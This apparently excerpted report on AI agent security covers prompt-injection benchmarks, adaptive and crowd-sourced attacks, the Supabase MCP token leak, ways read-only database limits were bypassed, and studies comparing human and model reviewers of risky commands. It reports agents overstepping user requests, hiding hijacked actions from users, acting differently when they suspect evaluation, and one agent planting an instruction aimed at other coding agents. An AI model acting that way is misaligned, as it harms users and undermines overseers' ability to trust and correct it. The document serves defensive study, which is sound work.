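Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, so its injection scores don't show that it is safer in every respect.

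OpenAI and Google have published less. Comparing the companies' cards, VentureBeat found one injection test in OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. The test covered connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gave a single score against known attacks. VentureBeat found no injection test in Google's card for the Gemini 3 series. Willison noted a short section on prompt injection in the card for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in June.

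Outside tests fill part of this gap. In late 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of safety results, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its injection figures. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Anthropic's models failed slightly more often. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that anyone can download, failed 94.3% of the time. A company that runs such a model on its own servers has a much greater need for restrictions in the harness and sandbox.

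Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which makes them more independent than tests commissioned by developers.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Tests could overstate resistance to injections, since a model that thinks a web page is part of a test has an extra reason to distrust it.

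### Why attackers who adapt do better

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the test began. If a model resists one, the attack is scored as a failure and nobody revises it. But an attacker can study the failure, change the wording or the route, and try again, and only one version has to work. Zou argues that fixed tests therefore create a false sense of security.

In July 2026, Willison described a flaw in the tool that Claude's chat assistant uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic had restricted the addresses the tool could open so that an attacker couldn't make Claude add private data to an address and then visit it. The tool would have scored perfectly on a test made up of such attacks, but it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the sequence of links Claude chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer.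 Anthropic has since blocked this attack.

Repeated attempts raise the success rate even when the attacker learns nothing about the defence. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding test, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

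Later models have also become more resistant to adaptive attacks. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses several automated search methods to write its attacks and reports how basic defences perform against non-adaptive attacks in a separate analysis.

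Attackers can also target the reviewer model. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed synthetic attacks to find auto mode's weak points. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### Thousands of people trying at once

Public competitions bring in human attackers who can invent methods that developers haven't thought of. Gray Swan ran one with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports 8,648 successes across 41 scenarios, which included coding agents, email assistants and agents that operate a computer.

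About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly across the models, a 0.5% rate still means about 100 successful attacks on Opus 4.5.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. This excludes attacks that the user could have spotted in the agent's reply, so the share of attempts that produced a harmful action may have been higher than the success rate. In all 8,648 successful attacks, a user relying on the agent's own account would have seen nothing wrong.

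These models are now old, and newer ones resist the same kinds of attack better, but attackers have also changed their methods. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warned when the tracker launched that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. Gray Swan reopened its competition for AI agents in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

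In an informal challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw agent a secret and invited people to extract it by emailing the agent. Willison reports that around 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded, although the volume of mail led Google to suspend the account.

The agent ran on Opus 4.6, and 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model in the graphical test. Irarrázaval had told the agent never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data out because of anything in an email. Those rules suited an agent whose job was to guard a secret, but an assistant that handles real correspondence has to act on some of what people write. The agent also read plain text instead of interpreting a screen.

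The challenge's results are encouraging, but they come from amateur attacks on a narrowly instructed agent. Willison still wouldn't use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

### Small rates over many exposures

Suppose an agent follows one planted instruction in a thousand. After 1,000 independent exposures, the chance that at least one attack has succeeded is:

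1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each exposure to a planted instruction has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 exposures and over 99.9% after 10,000. That rate is plausible for a strong model, since it is close to the 0.09% that Trajectory Labs measured for Claude without permission checks. The 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 over 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test would also work out to a little over 0.1% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

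Real attempts are not fully independent. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would have reached a 99% success rate within 24 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Attacks must have succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. The formula therefore overstates the risk when one attacker keeps repeating similar text, and fits better when many attackers send different texts to many users. In both cases, 1,000 exposures at a 0.1% success rate produce one success on average.

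An exposure means that a planted instruction reaches the agent. Somebody who uses an agent only on their own code may go a long time without one. A company whose agent answers a public email address gets as many as attackers choose to send. Irarrázaval's agent received 6,000 without leaking anything. If each attempt had independently had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have caused a leak, so the true rate for his agent was probably lower.

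Default refusals can still greatly lower these odds. If the harness stopped 19 of every 20 hijacked actions, as in the last section's example, the 63% chance would fall to about 5%. Too few attacks on Claude succeeded in the Trajectory Labs test to confirm that auto mode stops that large a share.

The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, which covers an earlier Gray Swan competition, quotes the researchers' warning that "a single successful exploit can compromise entire systems". The theft of Cline's publishing token was probably an example of this.

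### Attacks on real users

Most published prompt injections are demonstrations by researchers who report the flaw to the software's maker. Willison's collection for 2026 includes several against office software. In one, Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that made Microsoft's Copilot copy them into other documents, so they could spread from file to file. These demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but not that criminals are using it.

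Cline remains the clearest case of probable harm to real users. In another case, in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with safety filters off and internet access on. An agent running Mythos 5 mistook an outside software project for part of its task. Among other attacks, it hid an instruction in a bug report, aimed at other people's coding agents. The institute reported that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

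Criminals have also exploited assistants without planting instructions. In June, Willison described how hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. He thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, since the attackers simply asked and the bot had the authority to make the change.

Criminals seem increasingly interested in planted instructions. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they are developing tools to target AI agents this way. But in May 2026, Willison wrote that the major agent security disaster he expected had still not happened.

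Known cases may be few because such attacks are rare, because few agents have had enough access to be worth attacking, or because victims don't notice, since a hijacked agent can conceal what it did. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often ordinary users' agents meet planted instructions, so the success rates in these tests can't be converted into a user's yearly risk. In December 2025, Rehberger warned that companies were treating the lack of a successful attack as proof of good security, and dropping human oversight because "it worked last time".

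## Is a database agent safe if it can only read?

A company that can't rule out planted instructions may let its agent read the database but not change it. That protects the records from damage, but an attacker can still steal the customer list if the agent can read it and there is a way to get the contents out.

### How a support ticket could expose a private table

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could steal data from Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases for websites and apps. In the demonstration, which Willison (2025) summarised in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a developer has connected the coding tool Cursor to a database through Supabase's MCP server. An attacker files a support ticket with instructions for Cursor's agent to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.

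When the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent reads the planted instruction and may follow it. If it does, the attacker can open the ticket and find the tokens there.

The database accepts these queries because the agent connects through a privileged role, `service_role`. The other roles in the scenario are more limited, according to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*. Customers can create only their own tickets and messages. Human support staff can read and answer tickets but have no rights to sensitive tables.

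| Step | Right or setting that makes it possible |
|---|---|
| The attacker files the ticket | The public support form accepts text from any customer |
| The agent reads the planted instruction | The MCP server returns the ticket's text to the model |
| The agent reads the private table | `service_role` ignores the rules about which rows an account may see |
| The agent adds the tokens to the ticket | The role can write to any table, and the server's read-only mode is off |
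| Nobody stops the queries | The developer approves them, or a setting lets them run unasked |
| The attacker reads the tokens | Customers can see the messages on their own tickets |

If the agent had used the support staff's role, it could still have written to the ticket, but it would have had no tokens to put there. It might have copied other customers' tickets instead.

Read-only mode would have stopped this version of the attack by removing its way to send data out, which is one part of the lethal trifecta. Willison still saw "enormous risk" in a read-only connection and wanted Supabase's documentation to warn users more explicitly.

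### Supabase's reply and its current defaults

Supabase wrote in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. That is mildly reassuring, but stolen data is copied, so the original rows stay in place and a victim might not notice the theft.

Supabase also disputed the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, the database feature that controls which rows each account may use. It said the feature remained fully enforced, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The database enforced its rules, but those rules exempted the role the agent was using.

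Supabase had added a read-only mode and options to limit the server to one project and switch off groups of tools. It had also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the results, and tested the warnings on weaker models. It concluded that such guardrails "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and advised users never to connect an agent directly to production data.

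The reply's author first wanted to dispute General Analysis's set-up, then accepted that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database. Supabase therefore planned access tokens with narrower permissions and a production mode that would restrict riskier behaviour. In a May 2026 copy of its documentation, Supabase still required users who set up their own sign-in application to grant write access to every available permission category.

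Supabase's defaults depend on how the user connects. According to a July 2026 copy of the server's instructions, Supabase recommends using read-only mode and limiting the agent to a single project, and the addresses its dashboard generates include both settings. The basic address in those instructions includes neither, so a user who copies it gives the agent write access to every project in the account. Read-only mode runs SQL through a read-only database account and turns off other tools that make changes, such as the one that publishes new code to Supabase's servers.

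Cockroach Labs, which makes the CockroachDB database, starts its managed MCP server in read-only mode and requires consent before an agent can write. At Neon, another PostgreSQL host, users have to turn on read-only mode themselves by unticking "Full access" or adding a configuration setting, according to a February 2026 copy of its MCP page.

### What a read-only agent can still do

A read-only account that works as intended prevents the agent from changing or deleting rows, even if an attacker or a mistake prompts it to try, but it restricts only the database connection. PocketOS lost its production database through a request to its hosting company, which a read-only database account would not have stopped.

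A read-only agent can still read any secret its database account can see. A coding agent usually has other tools too, so it could leak a stolen token in a web address or through a shell command. A public chatbot needs no other tool to leak a secret, because its replies go to strangers. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

Read-only accounts also differ in how much they can read. PostgreSQL has a built-in role that can read every table in the database. Row-level rules still apply to that role, but the PostgreSQL documentation notes that an administrator may want to exempt accounts given this role.

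### Where the read-only limit is enforced

Telling the model not to write is the weakest way to keep a database agent read-only. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested a similar instruction, which told models which tools they could use. Across 200 tasks designed to tempt them, three models called forbidden tools in 4% to 37% of cases. The paper also tested a program placed between the agent and its tools, which hid the forbidden tools and rejected calls to them. This added less than 2 milliseconds per request. But hiding tools wouldn't make a general SQL tool read-only, because the same tool handles reading and writing.

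Some MCP servers instead inspect the text of each query. Wiz's *CVE-2025-59333* describes one that checked only whether the query began with `SELECT`, the SQL keyword for reading data. A query that begins with `SELECT` can still cause a change, for example by calling a function that makes one.

More elaborate checks have failed too. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that an incomplete list of forbidden inputs in AWS's PostgreSQL server let an attacker modify data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that planted content could make the same server run operating system commands on the database's host, even in its default read-only mode. The attack worked only if the database account had powerful extra rights.

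VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* describes another server that failed to check function names in one part of a query, so an attacker could read arbitrary files. These checks are fragile because SQL is a large language, and the checker has to account for everything the database will do with a query.

Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* attributes such flaws to how developers build the connection between an MCP server and its database. Akamai researchers examined about 300 official servers with an automated tool and found vulnerabilities in three popular projects. An automated search can miss flaws, so the other servers may also be vulnerable.

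### A limit that the query can end

A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as one unit. Making the transaction read-only is stronger than checking the query's text because the database itself rejects changes. Anthropic used this method in a PostgreSQL MCP server that it published as a reference for developers. The server opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's query inside it and then closed it.

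Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why a read-only transaction failed to protect the database. The server let the agent send several commands in a single call, and one of them could end the transaction. PostgreSQL correctly enforced the read-only limit until the transaction ended, then ran the remaining commands with the account's ordinary rights. In Datadog's test, those commands deleted every table.

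An outside researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release, and Datadog reported it independently the following April. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version, released a fix the day Datadog sent one. Anthropic corrected its source code in May 2025 and archived the project but didn't publish a corrected package. Three months later, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

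The fix accepts only one command per call and opens a new connection each time. The old server reused connections, so a query could change a setting that affected later users. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker could set a time limit so short that other people's queries failed. A restricted account protects the tables but does not prevent this kind of disruption.

In *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), Sawicki reported the same weakness in a read-only tool in ProxySQL, a program that sits in front of databases. The tool accepted several commands at once and relied on a weak list of forbidden text.

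Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a read-only setting that is off by default. An administrator can lock it on as soon as the connection opens, and a query then can't turn it off for the rest of the session. The setting also blocks many functions with side effects, such as one that disconnects another user.

### Why the account matters most

A restricted account doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous query, so the agent can't gain access by rephrasing its SQL. AWS calls a dedicated account with only the necessary privileges the "strongest control" against both AWS flaws, and recommends keeping the text check as a second layer. Such an account would lack the extra rights that the operating system attack needed.

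*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) tested several defences on a bookshop chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5. A read-only account stopped four of seven attacks. Two others read data the user should not have seen. Rewriting each query to cover only the current user's rows stopped both and took about 2 milliseconds.

The seventh attack used text planted in a product review. Neither account permissions nor query rewriting stopped it, because neither prevents a model from reading a malicious review that the user is allowed to see. The researchers blocked it with a second model that inspected query results before the chatbot received them. The inspection took about 0.4 seconds per query. They considered this only a partial defence, since an attacker might fool the second model too.

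### Reducing what the agent can read

In PostgreSQL, row-level security can enforce the same limits as those rewritten queries, but inside the database. Supabase's *Row Level Security* distinguishes grants, which control whether an account can read or change a table, from policies, which control which rows it can use. A policy could let each customer see only orders with their own customer number, even if the agent asks for every order.

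Row-level security works only if someone turns it on and writes the policies correctly. In September 2026, Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* reported that the security company UpGuard had read tables in 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in. More than half contained personal data. Some developers had left row-level security off, and others had written faulty policies. Supabase turns it on by default for tables created in its graphical editor, but not for those created by programs, which is how coding agents usually create tables.

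Policies are most useful when the agent connects as the person it is working for. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, October 2026) introduced a way for developers to offer their app's functions to customers' agents. Each tool call runs as the signed-in customer and needs no privileged key. An agent that follows a planted instruction could then reach only that customer's data. The benefit is smaller for a support worker whose account can open thousands of tickets.

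An administrator can also hide columns with a view, a saved query that behaves like a table. A view of the tickets might leave out email addresses and payment details. If the agent's account can read the view but not the underlying table, no query it writes can retrieve those columns. But the view won't remove a password that a customer typed into the message. In PostgreSQL, a view normally applies the row policies of its owner, so a view owned by a privileged account may expose every row.

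A copy of the production database protects the original from deletion and slow queries. But an exact copy contains the same secrets, so Supabase recommends obscuring real data before an agent uses the copy. The copy may also contain planted instructions. Copies are better suited to testing and questions about past trends than to work on new records, such as a ticket that arrived this morning.

The narrowest option is a set of fixed parameterised operations, like the shop's order lookup, because a hijacked agent can't invent a new one. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that developers then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. It proposes letting agents write any query while the database tracks which stored values contribute to the result. The rule is:

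∀o ∈ Q(D), ∀v ∈ D: (v ⇝ o) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(v)

No unsanitised value stored in the database may contribute to any row that a query returns to the agent. This rule would let an agent query prices freely while keeping raw customer messages away from it. An agent that has to read those messages still needs them sanitised, and nobody has a reliable way to sanitise ordinary language.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a way to keep text planted in a database from influencing a model that does data analysis. The model writes the query and the analysis code, and ordinary software runs them without showing the model any database content. A chart could still reveal private data to whoever sees it. This approach could count tickets by day, but it couldn't summarise complaints, because the model would have to read them.

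### A design for a support-ticket agent

Suppose the shop wants an agent to summarise each open ticket and draft a reply. The agent has to read what strangers write, so its designers assume that some of them will hijack it.

| Part of the design | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent has its own database account, which can read one view and add rows to a drafts table | Reading access tokens or the customer list, and changing or deleting existing records |
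| The view contains only open tickets and leaves out contact and payment columns | Leaking old tickets or those columns |
| The agent has two fixed operations, one to read a ticket and one to save a draft | Queries that end a transaction, change settings or overload the database |
| The harness starts a new session for each ticket and sets the ticket number itself | Using text in one ticket to obtain another customer's messages |
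| Only staff can read the drafts table | Returning stolen data through the ticket, as in the Supabase demonstration |
| The agent has no shell, web or email tool, and staff see drafts as plain text | Sending data out by another route, including an image that loads automatically |
| A member of staff reads each draft and sends it from their own account | Sending a reply that nobody has checked |

This agent can write to the database, so it isn't strictly read-only. It is still much safer than an agent that can read every table and has a shell, because a hijacked session holds only the attacker's own ticket and can't send it anywhere.

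An attacker could still make the agent write a false summary or put a harmful link in the draft. Staff should check any promised refund or change of bank details against the shop's records before they reply. If the owner wants to ask broader questions, such as which products get the most complaints, a separate agent can query a copy of the database that leaves out personal details and message text.

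## Who judges a risky command better, a person or a second model?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who face a long run of prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Suppose an agent requests approval for 1,000 commands in a month, five of them dangerous. One user rejects those five and 25 harmless commands that don't suit the task, while another rejects 30 harmless commands and approves all five dangerous ones. Both users approve 97% of the commands, but only the first blocks the dangerous ones. Codex's reviewer model approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz and colleagues, and fatigue can't explain that rate.

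The drop in rejections from 7% to 3% is also ambiguous. Users may have grown careless, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting. Finding out how well people judge commands requires measuring how many dangerous ones they stop.

### What developers say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

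Programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote did little better, and 61% of them often approved some type of action without a close look. Code review wouldn't catch the consequences, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. A warning alone is unlikely to make people review actions more closely, though it doesn't follow that awareness makes them careless.

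The survey also suggests why Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands. When asked why they interrupted an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan lets users check whether the agent is going in the right direction, which is what they mostly watch for.

These are self-reported habits, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots.

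Sometimes the approval prompt gives people too little information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Time pressure and trust affected how closely they checked actions. The researchers warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may just be tired.

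### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

For its August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

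The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and Claude Code's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer model blocked it | Reviewer model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
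| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The model reviewer missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught 6 of those. If each command had needed approval from both, 110 would still have run, so adding human review would have helped very little in this setting.

Fatigue seems to have made the testers worse. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. But even early on, they missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so showing them fewer prompts would not have been enough to make them good judges.

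Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how the vendor chose when to swap the prompt. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so part of the later decline could be due to which testers got that far.

People probably judge risky commands better on their own computers than they did in this test. The testers' own files weren't at risk, and they may have correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer about to erase a week of their own work has a much stronger reason to stop.

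The test also suited the reviewer model, because clearly dangerous commands are the easiest to recognise from their text. The mistakes in Anthropic's incident log were harder to recognise because the agent was doing something close to what its user had asked. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the model's score, though, because it blocked very few routine actions in Anthropic's tests on ordinary traffic.

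Anthropic designed and paid for this comparison, and it sells the product that did better. An independent study might find a much smaller gap, but the result would have to be off by more than 75 percentage points for people to be the better judges. Willison, who is sceptical of Anthropic's broader safety claims, readily accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but added that it would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

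### An experiment in which people did better

People stopped far more actions in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested 113 people with no software background. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

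One group of users approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group had help from a model, which allowed 8 actions by itself and passed the other 10 to the user. This group blocked 53.9%. Those 10 included all 7 overreaching actions, so a user approved every overreaching action that went ahead.

The first group had 34 people and the second had 44, so the gap of about six points could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 made people stricter.

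Several features of the study may explain why its participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They answered 18 prompts at most, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions, so people had reason to stay alert. But some overreach was easy to excuse. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

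A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could allow an action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions.

Yan's participants judged purchases and messages, so their results don't predict how developers would handle shell commands. They do show that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human judgement. How often people catch a bad action depends on the information in the prompt and how often they see one.

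### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

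Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is more realistic than the tester study, but it is weaker evidence about the reviewer. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. In a hypothetical case, each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contain serious harm. If the system flags 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally safe.

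Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional. Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes work themselves, so manual sessions may have involved more production systems and given the agent more chances to cause serious harm. About half of active terminal users had rules that let some shell commands run without individual approval, so a person may never have seen some of the harmful actions in manual sessions.

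Anthropic gives no session counts, so we can't tell how much of the gap might be chance. The result fits the tester study, but it can't establish that auto mode halves the risk for a given user.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Claude Code's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because Anthropic doesn't want tool results or the agent's explanations to influence the review. In its March account, Anthropic reported that the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. It caught the most when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for, because it didn't have the user's request.

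*Intent Contracts* (2026) points out that leaving out the agent's explanations has a drawback, because its stated reason for choosing an action could help the reviewer when a request is ambiguous. In the paper's own system, the planning model has no access to tools and must declare what it intends to do. The system checks this declaration rather than trusting it, so the agent can still explain its choices.

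Claude Code's reviewer compares each action with a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user approves it. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to change anything.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. This stage is quick and uses little compute, but in Anthropic's test it flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. In the second, the model reasons about each flagged action before answering, which cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%.

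It also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The share of real overreaching actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, and the share of synthetic data leaks missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. These error rates partly reflect Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

The agent looks for a safer route after a denial, so a mistaken block usually means it has to make one extra attempt. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, according to Anthropic's August announcement.

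Anthropic uses the reviewer alongside a separate scan of incoming content. An attacker has to get past the scan or manipulate the agent despite the scan's warning. The agent must then propose an action that the reviewer classifies as both safe and in line with the user's request.

### How often reviewer models are wrong

Anthropic's March test of ordinary actions used 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, so a rate of 0.4% means about 40 blocked calls. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases, or about 9 misses. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

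In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the user had not mentioned. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

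Given the 17%, Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for someone who had been skipping permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully approving every action.

Codex's Auto-review judges a narrower set of actions, mainly requests to go outside the sandbox, along with some calls to connected tools and visits to new websites. It doesn't review commands that delete files in a folder where the agent is allowed to write. OpenAI's policy lets low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed if no rule forbids them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

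Codex users can approve an action after it is denied, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. OpenAI says the retry goes back to the reviewer, which factors in the user's approval but may still deny the action.

The table gives the error rates that the two companies have published.

| Reviewer | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 ordinary actions | Blocked 0.4% |
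| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overreaching actions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | Blocked 0.9% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overreaching actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic injections that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | Missed 0.7% |
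| Codex, April 2026 | The same injections plus destructive deletions and data tampering | Missed 9.8% |

These figures don't show which reviewer is better. Each company wrote its own tests. OpenAI's dangerous cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's 52 came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that most of the additional misses in the last row were actions too minor to block. Both companies have also changed their reviewers since then.

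Auto mode did much worse in at least one outside test. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites testing in which its miss rate reached 81%, and 36.8% of actions fell outside the reviewer's scope. For example, auto mode lets an agent edit project files without review, so the agent can do damage through those edits. The range from 6% to 81% suggests that a miss rate depends at least as much on the choice of test cases as on the reviewer.

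### Judging a command by what it does

Reviewers that read only the text of a command, like people who read approval prompts, can't always tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project, this deletes a folder of files that the computer can easily regenerate. In another, the request and command are the same, but the project's own instructions for `clean` also delete the source code and its version history.

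Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of the container where the agent works, then runs the command there with the network disconnected. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to make. It summarizes this record in a report, usually about 1 kilobyte long, and a reviewer model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

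The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so a reviewer couldn't do well just by being strict. They also used SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which a careless approach to a reasonable request causes harm. The table compares Caper with auto mode's design when both ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and reviewer model.

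| Reviewer | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's design | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

A further test, outside Claude Code, measured how much the report helped. Without it, Caper's reviewer model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Asking the model to predict a command's effects also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins, apparently because it could identify possible dangers but had no way to rule them out.

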